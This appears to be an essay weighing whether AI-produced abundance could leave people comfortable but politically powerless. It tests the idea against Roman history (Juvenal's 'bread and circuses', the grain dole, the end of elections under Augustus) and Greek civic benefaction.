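# Material abundance as a route to political disempowerment under advanced AI

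## The argument, and what Juvenal meant by bread and circuses

"Bread and circuses" refers to food and entertainment that rulers give to people who have little say in government. The phrase comes from Juvenal's *Satire 10*, a Latin poem of the early second century AD. Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have revived the idea because AI might one day produce most goods and services with very little human work. A state, or a few owners of the machines, could then keep everybody comfortable while ordinary people lose their influence over government.

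Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, described how this might look in the United States in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi for the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded in December 2025. Elections still take place, but small groups inside the parties pick the candidates. These groups increasingly leave the choice to biased AI systems run by big technology companies, so the candidates who come through approve of what those companies are doing. Nobody has a job, so people live on whatever the state offers. Candidates compete on handouts, and the one with "the nicest material sops" wins. Voters go along with this because they are getting rich. Meanwhile, a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment, and shapes what the public reads and believes. Hadshar does not expect anyone to abolish the vote in a country like the United States, but in her scenario it stops affecting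 the decisions that matter.

### Welfare and power

The scenario depends on distinguishing people's welfare from their power. *Provision* here means goods, services or money that people receive other than as pay for work. *Leverage* is people's ability to force rulers or owners to take their interests into account, by striking, refusing to serve or pay taxes, voting or revolting. A population can have ample provision and no leverage. *Political disempowerment* is the lasting loss of people's ability to influence collective decisions, whatever their standard of living.

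Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that even an "enlightened welfare state", with everyone materially well off, would be a much worse future than one with proper representation. Part of her reason is that people on handouts have only the state's goodwill to rely on, which is a weak guarantee. Workers can withhold their labour in a general strike, and nobody can seize it from them.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) draw a similar distinction in *Gradual Disempowerment*. In "relative disempowerment", people keep their wealth and purchasing power, perhaps with less crime and better public services than before, but control less and less of what the economy and the state do. In "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to meet basic needs despite living in a rich economy. The relative kind is at issue here, and they suggest that visible prosperity could hide it.

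A LessWrong essay, *The blind spot in AI distribution debates*, discusses a related loss, in which people with a secure income might still be unable to start projects or solve problems without depending on a few dominant firms. That could happen in a country whose voters still control their government, so it differs from political disempowerment, though one could well lead to the other.

### The premises

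Nobody has stated the argument in one agreed form. Put together from these writers, it runs roughly as follows.

1. AI does nearly all the work that now earns people a wage, and most people come to live on provision.
2. The state, or the owners of the AI, provide generously enough to keep people comfortable.
3. Ordinary people have a say in government largely because rulers need their labour, taxes and military service, and that need gives them leverage.
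4. AI ends the need, and votes, laws and protest do not hold up for long without it.
5. Comfort and entertainment make people less inclined to use or defend the leverage they still have.
6. Whoever controls the income people live on gains leverage over them, and can use it to stop them from recovering their influence.

If all six premises hold, people live well but permanently lose their political influence. Premise 1 is a forecast, so history cannot test it. Most of the others are claims about how people and governments behave, for which history provides some evidence.

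Premises 2 and 4 are in tension, because rulers who no longer need the people have no clear reason to feed them well. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, expects the same loss of need to lead to neglect, since a state that taxes AI capital instead of workers loses its reason to look after its citizens. Even if an AI economy made provision very cheap, rulers might still not provide it. Hadshar points out that rich countries today let people in poor countries starve, although preventing it would cost them very little. She does expect some redistribution by default, mostly within wealthy states, but she treats mass starvation elsewhere as a serious possibility. A comfortable disempowerment therefore depends on rulers who are free to neglect people but choose not to, whether out of conviction, habit or some remaining fear.

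Qureshi questioned premise 4, noting that retired and unemployed people produce little measured economic output but still vote. Hadshar granted that beliefs about who deserves a say matter, but she did not want to rely on them, because only a minority of the world's people live in democracies and opinions could shift quickly once AI produces much of what people read. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, raise a similar objection about income. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI able to do essentially all the work that people do.) They report a common worry that a universal basic income, a regular cash payment from the state to everyone, would rest on a "fragile equilibrium" once labour is nearly worthless. They suggest that this may be too fatalistic, since almost every developed country already makes large transfers to the elderly, the disabled and the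 destitute. This is a fair objection, but those groups live among a majority who still work and pay taxes, and premise 4 concerns a society in which hardly anyone does.

According to Premise 6, the usual remedy for lost wages contributes to disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the state makes up for those wages by distributing AI wealth, it will fund its citizens instead of being funded by them. Citizens then lose economic influence over the state, which gains economic leverage over them.

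On how long such an arrangement would last, Qureshi pointed out that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union both fell. Hadshar replied that rival powers played a large part in both collapses, and that a single world power would have no rivals. She also thought AI might make it possible to enforce a deal between rulers indefinitely, but admitted that nobody knows whether the technology will allow it.

### Bargain, pacification, dispensability

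People who invoke bread and circuses usually have one of three stories in mind, and often more than one at once.

The most familiar version is a *bargain*, in which people give up power in return for goods. They may do so knowingly, or by voting for one attractive handout after another without noticing that they are also giving up power. Either way, they had power to trade, and the goods (or a believable promise of them) came before the loss.

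*Pacification* starts later, after people have already lost their power by force or through economic change. Goods and entertainment then keep them from trying to get it back. Ian Betteridge reads Rome this way in *Frumentatio!* (2026), an opinion piece on his blog. He writes that large slave-worked estates had absorbed the small farms of free citizens, and that Rome used free grain to manage the citizens who had lost their land. He sees the same logic in Elon Musk's call for a "universal high income" paid by the US government, which would leave the ownership of AI unchanged. But he also recalls an older argument from the left that someone who can live without a job can refuse bad terms from an employer. Provision may therefore give people more leverage over employers while making them dependent on the state.

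In the remaining story, *dispensability*, the provider no longer needs the people for anything. It can reduce or withdraw whatever they receive, and they have no way to punish it for doing so. An alert and furious population would be in the same position as a contented one, so dispensability does not require premise 5, which the bargain and pacification both depend on.

The idea that rulers pacify the people also conflicts with the idea that rulers can do without them. A ruler who neither needed nor feared the people would have no reason to entertain them. Rulers who spend money to keep a crowd quiet presumably believe that the crowd could hurt them. If so, the crowd still has some leverage, and the grain or the games are partly evidence of it.

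The French writer Étienne de La Boétie was already mixing the ideas of bargain and pacification in *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude* (1576). The *Discourse* tells how a conqueror of the Lydians gave them brothels, taverns and public games and never again had to use the sword against them. This is pacification, since the conquest came first. Yet a few lines later it calls plays and gladiators both "the price of their liberty", which implies a bargain, and "the instruments of tyranny", which implies that a ruler uses them on people he already controls.

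Hadshar's scenario also contains all three stories: voters choose the best handout, growing wealth keeps them content, and nobody has labour to withhold. But the companies' hold over who becomes a candidate and what people believe would take away most of the public's influence even if the handouts were small. In her telling, provision helps to explain why people put up with the arrangement, but explains much less of how the oligarchs came to be in charge.

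### Rome from the assemblies to the emperors

Romans dated their Republic from 509 BC, when, according to tradition, they drove out their kings. Under the Republic, adult male citizens voted in popular assemblies, which passed laws, judged some criminal cases, and elected the magistrates who governed the city and commanded its armies. The Senate, a council drawn from the elite, guided much of Rome's policy. Candidates courted the ordinary citizens, known as the plebs, and some candidates bought votes.

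Romans fought intermittent civil wars from 91 to 31 BC. The eventual winner, Octavian, took the name Augustus in 27 BC, and his rule began the Principate, the period up to the third century AD in which emperors governed but kept the republican offices in form. The historian Bret Devereaux notes on his blog, *Collections*, that Augustus eventually moved nearly all the assemblies' power to the Senate or himself. Both the "bread" and the "circuses" predate that transfer of power. The Romans traced chariot racing back to the time of the kings, and the grain dole, a monthly ration sold cheaply and later given free to registered citizens, began while the assemblies still made law.

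### Sejanus and the crowd

Juvenal wrote roughly a century after Augustus, under the emperors Trajan and Hadrian. *Satire 10* is about prayer. People ask the gods for riches, power, eloquence, long life and beauty, and what they get destroys them. His example for power is Sejanus, who commanded the imperial guard under the second emperor, Tiberius. Tiberius withdrew to Capri and left Sejanus to run Rome. In AD 31 Tiberius turned against him, and Sejanus died along with his family and many followers.

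Juvenal describes the street on that day. Sejanus's statues are melted down and made into frying pans and slop-pails. One man says he never liked Sejanus. Another asks what the charge was and who gave evidence, hears that there was only a long letter from Capri, and asks nothing more.

In lines 72–81, Juvenal says that the mob follows fortune, as it always does, and hates the condemned. If the old emperor had been caught off guard and killed, the same people would have hailed Sejanus as Augustus within the hour. In G. G. Ramsay's 1918 translation, the public has long since cast off its cares, "now that no one buys our votes". The people who once gave out commands, consulships and legions no longer meddle, and long for only two things, *panem et circenses*. Right afterwards, frightened men hurry to trample the body of Caesar's enemy and make sure that their slaves see them do it, so that nobody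 can denounce them later.

Devereaux points out that in these lines the people first lose the ability to sell their votes, then stop caring about public affairs, and only then wish for bread and games. In the Poetry in Translation version, too, the mob sheds its sense of responsibility "when they lost their votes, and the bribes". Juvenal never says that emperors bought the people's power with grain, or that grain and racing kept the people down. When he returns to the subject some thirty lines later, he describes subjection by violence, at the hands of an unnamed man who broke the Romans and brought them under his whip. Ramsay's note identifies the man as Caesar, and Devereaux thinks he could be Caesar or Augustus.

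This counts fairly directly against the bargain story. People buy votes because they need them, and in Juvenal's telling nobody is buying any more. The people can now only wish, and they do so anxiously. The Latin is *anxius optat*, which Ramsay softens to "longs eagerly". They do not sound like a population that games have lulled into contentment. If the lines fit any of the three stories, it is probably dispensability, with people waiting to see what someone else will give them. Even that fit is loose, because Juvenal's subject is the crowd's fickleness and fear, and he does not say what the emperors needed from it.

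Juvenal is also hard to interpret. Satire was a genre of harsh and often playful social criticism, and scholars disagree about how far the bad-tempered narrator of these poems is a pose. Devereaux takes the bad temper mostly at face value. The lines also clash with the rest of the poem, since Juvenal sneers at the people for giving up power in a passage that teaches that power is a foolish thing to want. His next examples are Cicero and Demosthenes, who were killed for their eloquence in defence of free government, and he treats eloquence as another thing people should not pray for. The ending is just as hard to interpret, because it recommends "a sound mind in a sound body" only as a grudging suggestion for people who insist on offering the gods a pig's entrails and some sausages.

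Devereaux suspects that later readers added the causal story. Elite schoolboys of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries learned Latin by reading Juvenal, and they could readily use his phrase to disparage a growing electorate or a programme to feed the poor.

Tacitus, a senator and historian of Juvenal's time, offers better ancient support for the bargain. Early in Book I of the *Annals*, he writes that Augustus won over the army with gifts, the people with cheap grain and everyone with the pleasures of peace, and then gradually took over the work of the Senate, the magistrates and the laws. Here grain does come before the loss of power, but it is one inducement among several. Tacitus also says there was no opposition because the boldest men had already died in battle or in the proscriptions, the official lists of enemies whom anyone could kill.

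Almost nobody alive when Octavian took sole power had seen the Republic work well. Devereaux concludes that the Romans gave up their votes mainly for an end to the killing, and that bread had little to do with it. This was still a kind of bargain, in which Octavian offered safety, though he had done much of the killing himself.

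## The Roman grain dole and the end of voting

If Romans traded their votes for bread, the dole should have begun before they lost the vote, and rulers should have handed out more grain as they took the votes away. Enough dates and quantities survive to check this. They also help test the rival idea of pacification, in which the grain only kept people quiet afterwards. For both explanations, it matters how much the dole was worth to its recipients.

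### How the dole worked

Roman officials tried to steady grain prices long before anyone received a ration. Harvests varied widely, and people in the city, who grew no grain, paid more after bad ones. Devereaux notes that the Roman historian Livy dates the first such efforts to 508 BC, a year after the Republic began, and that Rome was regularly importing grain from Sicily and Sardinia by the end of the third century BC. In 123 BC Gaius Gracchus, one of the tribunes whom the plebs elected each year to protect their interests, made cheap grain an entitlement. The popular assembly passed his law, which let citizens in Rome buy a set amount every month at a low, fixed price. The amount was probably 5 modii, or about 33 kilograms of wheat. Revenue from the overseas provinces paid for the subsidy.

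Later politicians kept changing the terms. Sulla, who became dictator in 82 BC, probably stopped the distributions altogether, and they resumed in the years after his death. In 58 BC the tribune Publius Clodius made the grain free. His enemies complained that this cost the state nearly a fifth of its revenue, which may well be an exaggeration. The number of recipients grew until Julius Caesar cut it from 320,000 to 150,000, according to *The Life of Julius Caesar* by Suetonius, a contemporary of Juvenal. The list grew again under Augustus until he capped it at 200,000 in 2 BC, and it stayed near that level.

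Only citizen men living in Rome could be on the list. Devereaux thinks a man probably also had to be legally independent, which would in effect limit each household to one ration. Caesar had the recipients counted street by street with the help of landlords, and each year officials replaced those who had died with citizens still waiting for a place. An online essay, *Augustus and the Plebs*, puts the city's free male population at 320,000 or more, which would leave at least 120,000 men buying all their grain under Augustus.

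Suetonius writes in *The Life of Augustus* that Augustus planned to give out tickets for four months' grain three times a year, because monthly distributions called people away from their work too often. Recipients begged him to go back to the monthly system, and he did. Suetonius does not explain why they preferred it, but a family in a rented room would have struggled to store 20 modii of wheat. The story implies that many recipients had work.

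By the end of Augustus's reign, a prefect of the annona oversaw the city's grain supply, both the dole and the much larger quantity that people bought. This was a senior post. Tacitus records that when Tiberius succeeded Augustus in AD 14, the two consuls swore loyalty first, followed by the commander of the imperial guard and the grain prefect, and then by the rest of the Senate, the soldiers and the people.

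### What the ration was worth

Five modii a month is 60 a year. Devereaux, citing Paul Erdkamp's *The Grain Market in the Roman Empire* (2005), puts the basic needs of an ordinary household, with two adults and probably several children, at between 100 and 200 modii. The dole covered between 30 and 60 per cent of a family's grain. The grain came unmilled, and the bakeries that ground it kept a percentage as payment. The dole included no oil, wine or vegetables, and did not cover rent. Emperors did not replace the grain with bread and add oil, pork and wine until the third century AD, about two hundred years after elections had ended.

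A man living alone did better, since the ration would have fed him and perhaps one other person. Devereaux doubts there were many such men, because more than 95 per cent of Romans married in the places where historians can measure the marriage rate. He acknowledges that the capital may have been different.

These quantities bear on the old complaint that the dole encouraged idleness. In *Pro Sestio* (56 BC; trans. R. Gardner, 1958), Cicero told a jury that the masses had liked Gracchus's law because it gave them plenty of food without work. "Loyal citizens" had opposed it because they expected the masses to give up industry for idleness, and because it drained the treasury. Cicero sided with the opponents and was describing events from before he was born. Gracchus's recipients still had to pay for their grain. Even after it became free, a family had to find the rest of its grain and all its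 other food. Most poor men in Rome were day labourers who could not count on finding work each morning, so the dole would have helped them through days without pay. Some may have used it to turn down the worst jobs, but nobody recorded how many.

The dole's share of Rome's grain is harder to establish. Two hundred thousand men each received 60 modii a year, or 12 million modii in total. Devereaux estimates that people still bought about 80 per cent of the city's grain, which leaves a fifth for the dole. But Geoffrey Rickman, whose *The Corn Supply of Ancient Rome* (1980) is the standard work, put the city's total needs at 40 million modii, which would make the dole's share 30 per cent. Erdkamp's minimum figure for the city, 150,000 tonnes, would raise it to about half. Devereaux's 80 per cent is therefore at the high end of the plausible range. Rome had a large commercial grain market on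 any of these estimates, and people bought nearly all their other food.

Devereaux once put the dole's annual cost to the treasury at around 60 million sesterces, compared with well over 400 million for the army under Augustus. *Augustus and the Plebs* puts it at about 30 million, including administration. For 12 million modii, these estimates work out at 5 and 2.5 sesterces per modius, so much of the disagreement may be about the price of wheat. Even the higher estimate is no more than 15 per cent of the army's cost. A year's ration was worth roughly 150 to 300 sesterces to the recipient.

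The number of recipients is the most reliable of these figures, because ancient writers give it and the state kept lists. The size of the ration is fairly certain for the Principate but only probable for Gracchus's time. Household needs, the city's total consumption and the cost are modern estimates, and any of them could be wrong by a factor of two.

### The bargain against the dates

Romans went on holding contested elections for most of the 96 years between Gracchus's law in 123 BC and the start of Augustus's Principate in 27 BC, so the bargain story fits the order of events better than their timing. Voters also did not simply reward whoever gave them grain. Two years after Clodius made it free, Cicero told a jury that two tribunes who had opposed the popular politicians had since been elected praetors, the magistrates ranking just below the consuls. Another tribune, who had made a great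 show of being the people's friend, had lost an election for a lesser office and failed to carry even his own tribe, or voting district. Cicero drew partisan conclusions from these results, but he could hardly have invented them in front of jurors who remembered the elections.

Violence did the assemblies much more obvious damage. In January 57 BC a tribune was due to propose a law recalling Cicero from exile. Cicero's enemies occupied the Forum during the night with armed men, attacked the tribune and killed some of his supporters. Cicero describes bodies in the Tiber and people mopping up blood with sponges, though he may have exaggerated, since he was the injured party. He blamed Clodius, the same man who had made the grain free, which gives some support to a weaker version of the bargain. Free grain may have won a following for a politician whose gangs then made it dangerous to vote.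 Cicero denied this. He said that handouts no longer stirred up the people, who welcomed peace after so much disorder, and that his opponents had to hire their crowds.

Caesar cut both the grain dole and the people's say in elections, which is the opposite of what the bargain predicts. According to Suetonius, who records both changes in the same chapter, he took control of half the elections below the consulship by sending the tribes short notes naming the men he wanted, and left the other half to the people. Caesar's gifts are a large complication, however. Suetonius lists 400 sesterces for every man of the people, plus grain and oil, and a year's rent remitted for poorer tenants. The cash alone was worth more than a year on the dole.

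Augustus did the same on a bigger scale. His own account, *The Deeds of the Divine Augustus*, lists three gifts of 400 sesterces a man and twelve distributions of grain in a single year at his own expense, each reaching at least 250,000 people. These gifts are better evidence for the bargain story than the dole is, because they came from the men who were taking power, at about the time they were taking it. They also changed people's position in a way that the quantity of grain does not show. An assembly of citizens had voted for Gracchus's grain and could vote for more, but people depended on Augustus himself for his gifts.

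Still, he did not abolish elections in exchange. Suetonius says he revived them, and that on election days he gave 1,000 sesterces to each member of the two tribes he belonged to, so that they would not seek money from the candidates. By the estimates above, that was between three and seven years' worth of grain, so votes were evidently still expensive to buy.

People also still fought over elections. Cassius Dio, a senator writing in the early third century AD, reports in his *Roman History* (1917 Loeb translation) that people rioted over a vacant consulship in 21 BC, while Augustus was away in Sicily. In 19 BC another consular election led to murders, and Augustus ended the dispute by appointing a consul himself. Dio thought it remarkable that people rioted when they had so little authority over the elections or the offices. Many of the rioters were presumably receiving free grain, but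 they still cared who became consul.

The elections ended by stages after that. After further disorder in AD 7, Augustus personally appointed all the magistrates, and from the next year he posted lists of the candidates he favoured. In AD 14 Tiberius moved the elections into the Senate. Tacitus reports that the emperor had already been choosing men for the most important posts, that the people responded only with "idle murmurs", and that senators were glad to stop buying and begging for votes. A. S. Kline's 2017 translation limits the change to the election of praetors, but the Latin uses only the general word for elections. Edward Gibbon, in a note to *Decline & Fall*, took the phrase "for the first time" in this passage as a hint of a later, failed attempt to restore the elections. Caligula did restore them in AD 38, but soon withdrew them.

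Tacitus mentions no extra grain in AD 14 to make up for the lost vote. Augustus's will left 435,000 gold pieces to the state and the people that year, which Tacitus describes as the only bequest beyond the usual scale, but he does not connect it with the elections.

### Peace or grain

Devereaux's explanation, exhaustion after the civil wars, rests partly on how many men fought in them. For his master's thesis he estimated that Italy supplied an average of about 170,000 soldiers a year from 91 to 31 BC. He now calls the estimate sloppy and thinks the real number was somewhat lower, but that would still mean sixty years of mobilisation at about the level of the worst years of the war against Hannibal. Most of the fighting was between Romans. Romans also faced proscriptions in 82 and 43 BC, land confiscations, and interruptions to the grain shipments when Sextus Pompey's fleet held Sicily.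 Tacitus gives some support to this explanation, writing that as Augustus grew old, a few people talked about the blessings of liberty but more feared another war.

Exhaustion from the civil wars is a better explanation for 27 BC than for AD 14. The election riots of 21 and 19 BC came only about a decade after the wars ended, and people who were worn out would not have killed each other over a consulship. By AD 14 Rome had been free of civil war for more than forty years, and the younger generation had no memory of the fighting. It seems more likely that Romans gave up the elections because the emperor already controlled the results that mattered, including who became consul. Exhaustion helps to explain how Augustus gained that control.

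Tacitus, in his remark about cheap grain, gives provision a larger role than Devereaux does. Dio's account of 22 BC fits this view best. Floods, disease and famine struck Rome that year, and people decided it was because Augustus was not consul. A crowd shut the senators in the senate house and threatened to burn it down unless they voted to make him dictator. The crowd then begged Augustus to accept, and also to take charge of the grain supply, as the general Pompey had done a generation earlier.

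In this case, people did try to give a man power in the hope that he would feed them. Augustus turned down the dictatorship, tearing his clothes when he could not otherwise restrain the crowd, but took charge of the grain supply. He later claimed to have freed the whole city from fear and danger within a few days, at his own expense. That speed is more believable if merchants had been holding grain back for a higher price and released it when he took over than if new grain had to arrive by sea. Devereaux describes the dole as working similarly, since hoarding made less sense when everyone knew that the emperor held a large stock.

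Markelov, a historian at Samara University, argues that Augustus did not provoke the crowd, which was reacting to the shortage and had no wish to get rid of the Senate as such. *Rome without Augustus*, an essay from the same website as *Augustus and the Plebs*, suggests that he benefited all the same, because feeding the people was central to an emperor's claim to rule and the senators had just learned how exposed they were without him. But the crowd could not have given him much power that he didn't already have. He had beaten his last rival in 31 BC, and Dio says he turned down the dictatorship because he already had more power and honour than a dictator. The episode shows how grain made people prefer Augustus to the Senate, but it doesn't explain how he became stronger than the Senate.

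Citizens outside the capital also don't fit the idea that Romans traded their votes for grain. After 88 BC Rome extended citizenship across Italy, so most citizens lived elsewhere and had to travel to Rome to vote. When elections ended, they lost the vote just as the plebs of the capital did, but they had no share in the monthly grain. If the dole were the reason people gave up voting, these citizens should have objected the most. Yet they too seem to have accepted Augustus. Like the people of Rome, they had seen the civil wars end and lived under an army that answered to one man.

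### What hungry crowds could do

The evidence for pacification is better, at least on the rulers' side. Suetonius quotes Augustus as writing that he had been strongly inclined to abolish the grain distributions for good, because people relied on them and neglected farming. He gave up the idea because he was sure that somebody would one day bring them back "through desire for popular favour". He evidently thought that the people's favour was still worth having, and that a rival could win it with grain.

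He also had recent experience of what happened when grain ran short. *Augustus Makes a Vow* (Lott, 2025) describes unrest among the plebs from AD 5 to 9 over food shortages and wars near Italy. In AD 6, after a famine, a fire and a new tax, people talked openly of revolution and put up notices at night. Augustus doubled the free ration and put former consuls in charge of grain and bread sales. The next spring, a woman cut letters into her arm during a religious festival and began to prophesy. Dio says Augustus knew she was pretending but acted as though he believed her and made a public vow, because he thought he had to do whatever might calm the crowd. Lott connects the vow with two altars Augustus set up in August of that year to Ceres and Ops, goddesses of the harvest. Lott considers the episode typical, because emperors regularly dealt with unrest in the city through personal appeals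 instead of force.

In one severe shortage, probably the same one, Augustus expelled from Rome the slaves who were for sale, the schools of gladiators, and all foreigners except doctors and teachers. Citizens, by contrast, received extra grain. Both measures stretched the supply, and the difference in treatment fairly closely matches who could make trouble for him.

During a food shortage in AD 51, a crowd surrounded the emperor Claudius in the Forum, shouted abuse and pelted him with crusts of bread, and he barely got back to the palace. Suetonius writes in *Divus Claudius* that he took particular care over the city's provisions. After the attack he did everything he could to bring in grain, even in winter, when ships normally stayed in port. He promised to cover merchants' losses from storms and offered rewards to people who built ships. The crowd had made the emperor spend money and change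 policy without having a vote.

In AD 190 a crowd brought down Cleander, a former slave who ran the empire because the emperor Commodus took little interest in governing. During a grain shortage, a protest that began at the chariot races turned into a march on the villa outside Rome where Commodus was staying. Cleander sent cavalry, who killed some of the marchers but failed to stop the rest. Commodus was frightened and had Cleander executed. Papirius Dionysius, the prefect in charge of the grain supply, had reportedly made the shortage worse on purpose so that people would blame Cleander. If so, the crowd was partly serving one official's plot against another. Commodus stayed in power for two more years, until members of his household murdered him.

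Whether this counts as political power depends on the definition. It was certainly leverage, because the crowd could make trouble for an emperor and he planned with that in mind. It sometimes worked on matters other than food. Augustus reportedly left poorer citizens out of a census in AD 4 for fear that they would rebel if disturbed. After he banished his daughter Julia to an island, popular pressure persuaded him to let her move to the mainland, though not to come home.

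But the crowd's leverage was a poor substitute for the vote. When people complained about the price of wine, Augustus told them that his son-in-law had built enough aqueducts for nobody to go thirsty. A riot could make an emperor find grain or sacrifice a minister, but it gave people no part in choosing the next minister or deciding on wars and taxes. They had to riot again each time they wanted something. Rioting also worked only for people who could reach the emperor. Egyptian farmers, who grew much of Rome's grain and handed it over as tax, were too far away to threaten him.

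Under the Principate, the plebs had little political power on most questions but kept leverage over a few. Emperors no longer needed their votes, yet kept feeding some 200,000 of them for centuries. They did so partly out of habit and partly because of the emperor's reputation as a provider, but the scramble for grain after each riot suggests that they were also afraid. A ruler whose guards could reliably keep any crowd away from him would have had less reason to feed them.

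## Gifts from the rich in Greek and Roman cities

Few cities outside Rome had anything like the grain dole. Their people relied on the market, on funds run by the city and on rich fellow citizens, who paid for temples, baths, festivals, banquets, oil and occasionally grain. Historians call this practice euergetism, from the Greek *euergetes*, "benefactor". In one way it is closer than the dole to an economy owned by a few people, because the givers were private owners who could decide what to give. Most of the evidence comes from inscriptions in Greek cities, especially in Asia Minor (modern Turkey) during the first two centuries AD, when Rome ruled them.

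### How the exchange worked

A donor usually began with a public promise. At Ephesus in AD 104, Gaius Vibius Salutaris came before the popular assembly and offered to endow a festival. *On the Political Sociology of the Imperial Greek City* (Zuiderhoek 2008) describes how assemblies negotiated the details of such offers and passed decrees to confirm them. The city then voted the donor honours, such as a crown, a front seat at the theatre, or a statue with an inscription praising his virtues. Cities gave some donors the title "father" or "mother of the city".

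These honours confirmed that the donor belonged among the people fit to govern. They also made it harder to stop giving, because citizens who called a man their father expected him to look after them, and rival families could see what they had to match. Inscriptions often listed the gifts of a donor's ancestors, so his children inherited the reputation and the expectations.

Some cities voted the honours before receiving the gift. The historian Marc Domingo Gygax calls these "proleptic" honours. According to a 2022 review of his book *Benefaction and Rewards in the Ancient Greek City*, a man who had accepted them supposedly had little choice but to make the gift, though some may have taken the honours and given too little.

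An unusually precise inscription from Sebastopolis, in Asia Minor, gives the sums for one gift, which Arjan Zuiderhoek works through in *No Free Lunches* (2013). During what was probably a shortage, a benefactor bought 2,000 *kuproi* of grain, about 26 tonnes, at 4 denarii (16 sesterces) each. He sold the grain to the townspeople at 2 denarii each, so he lost 4,000 of the 8,000 denarii he had spent.

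If 5,000 people bought the grain, each got about 5 kilograms, enough for roughly a week. All of the grain together would have covered one month of the Roman dole for 800 men. Even the reduced price was about a third higher than what Zuiderhoek takes to be normal. Still, 4,000 denarii was a lot for one man to lose, nearly a sixth of the 25,000 denarii that was commonly the minimum property requirement for city councillors.

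He sold the grain even though giving it away should have earned him more honour. Zuiderhoek points out that people expected the rich to keep food prices fair, and that a cheap sale met this expectation directly. The sale also reached poor people whose goodwill was of little use to a donor. Most of the rich could not have afforded to give away food on a large scale, because feeding a town of 5,000 for a year would have cost around 140,000 denarii.

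### What the gifts cost, and whether cities could demand them

Zuiderhoek collected more than 500 recorded gifts from Asia Minor for *The Politics of Munificence in the Roman Empire* (2009). According to Masunaga's (2012) review, Zuiderhoek estimated that gifts took only about 3 to 5 per cent of the elite's income. On his model, an average city that spent 50,000 denarii a year could have managed without benefactors. Taxes would have paid for 30 to 60 per cent of its spending, and he supposed that public land and other public income covered the rest.

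Both estimates are rough. Masunaga doubted that any real city resembled the average one, since a rich port and a small inland town had very different finances. The income estimate starts from some of the most expensive gifts on record, which probably pushes it up, but nobody knows how many smaller gifts went unrecorded. In his thesis, *Citizens, Elites and Benefactors* (2006), Zuiderhoek notes that most contributions to public buildings were partial, such as a repair or a few columns for a temple. He thinks gifts very probably did little to raise most townspeople's standard of living. If he is right, any political effect the gifts had did not come from making people comfortable.

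These gifts were not entirely voluntary. Some cities charged new councillors an entrance fee, and magistrates were expected to spend their own money while in office. A 2022 review of the essay collection *Benefactors and the Polis* argues that semi-compulsory contributions from the rich paid for most public goods, and that the Roman state later enforced them as obligations. On this view, euergetism was what competitive men gave beyond what they already owed.

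Crowds also applied pressure, especially over food. At Aspendus, under the emperor Tiberius, landowners held back grain for export during a shortage, and a crowd nearly burned a magistrate alive. The story comes from a biography of a wonder-worker, who saves the magistrate, so the details are doubtful, but other cities had similar trouble. People in Prusa accused the orator Dio Chrysostom of hoarding grain, apparently wrongly. In AD 93 a Roman governor had to order grain owners in Antioch, in Pisidia, to sell. A city could therefore press its rich men to contribute and charge them for office, but it had much less control over who made the larger gifts, or when.

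### Veyne's case against bribery

The French historian Paul Veyne made euergetism a major subject with *Le pain et le cirque* (1976), translated as *Bread and Circuses*. Despite the title, he rejected the idea that the rich used gifts to buy the people off or to turn them away from politics.

Veyne dated euergetism from about 300 BC to AD 300. In his account, which Domingo Gygax sets out in *Evergetismo e historia*, the Greek cities came under the rule of "notables", men whose wealth and prestige gave them the time and money for public office. The institutions stayed democratic in form, but the notables came to think of politics as their own business, and other citizens gradually withdrew from it.

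Veyne argued that the notables would have kept their power without giving anything. Gifts did not protect their estates either, because relations between rich and poor depended on the emperor's legions and the governor's courts, which no city assembly controlled. He also rejected the theory that gifts restored a social balance. He thought the poor were not demanding one, because people mostly adapt to the conditions they know and come to see them as legitimate.

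Veyne's own explanation was that people in a superior position like to show it. A donor's gifts expressed the "social distance" between him and ordinary citizens, and with it his claim to govern them. Giving was also satisfying in itself, and some donors wanted the city to remember them after death. Veyne accepted that donors also faced social pressure. The people came to see gifts as an acquired right and made a noisy protest (he called it a *charivari*) against a notable who refused. But they were defending the custom of giving, and did not question the notables' rule.

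If Veyne was right, neither the bargain nor pacification describes these cities well. His account also suggests that rulers who no longer need the people might still provide for them as a form of display. Such provision could continue even if the people had no leverage, but it would follow the donor's taste. Only about 3 per cent of the gifts in Zuiderhoek's collection were food.

Veyne is convincing about property, since townspeople could do little against a legion, but he probably underrated the crowd. Mobs were a danger to magistrates during shortages, and fear of them gave the rich a practical reason to sell grain cheaply.

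### Other explanations

In *Les cités grecques et leurs bienfaiteurs* (1985), Philippe Gauthier objected that Veyne had mixed examples from very different times and places. Gauthier studied the wording of the decrees and found that early Hellenistic cities, in the period after Alexander the Great, formally registered foreigners as benefactors but merely thanked their own citizens for particular services. He thought the cities withheld the title from citizens to avoid creating a privileged class.

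Gauthier dated the main change to the second century BC, when the Hellenistic kingdoms were in decline. Kings had paid for many of the largest projects, and cities now had to turn to their richest citizens. These men began to receive the kind of honours cities had once reserved for kings, and their families became a nearly hereditary elite. In the introduction to *Benefactors and the Polis* (2020), Domingo Gygax and Zuiderhoek connect the same change with Rome's arrival in the Greek world.

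If Gauthier's dates are right, citizens accepted gifts for well over a century while still running their own cities, so gifts alone did not disempower them. Their position seems to have weakened when they had fewer providers to turn to and a foreign power favoured rule by the rich.

Zuiderhoek (2009) starts from the sudden growth of euergetism in the first two centuries AD. Wealth was also becoming more concentrated, probably because a growing population pushed up the rents landowners could charge. Politics was becoming more oligarchic too. Councillors now sat for life, and they chose new members themselves or passed their seats to their sons. Where people still elected magistrates, the councillors drew up the list of candidates, much as party insiders do in Hadshar's scenario for the United States. Yet the citizens of these cities still thought of themselves as a community of equals.

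In Zuiderhoek's view, gifts eased the resulting tension by giving poorer citizens a share in civic life, through baths, festivals and temples, and a sign that their citizenship still counted. Cash handouts could also show people their rank. At Sillyon the councillors and elders received the most, a privileged group of "assembly men" came next, and ordinary citizens received less. Marcus Chin dates the spread of individual cash handouts to the early first century AD and traces it partly to the example of handouts at Rome.

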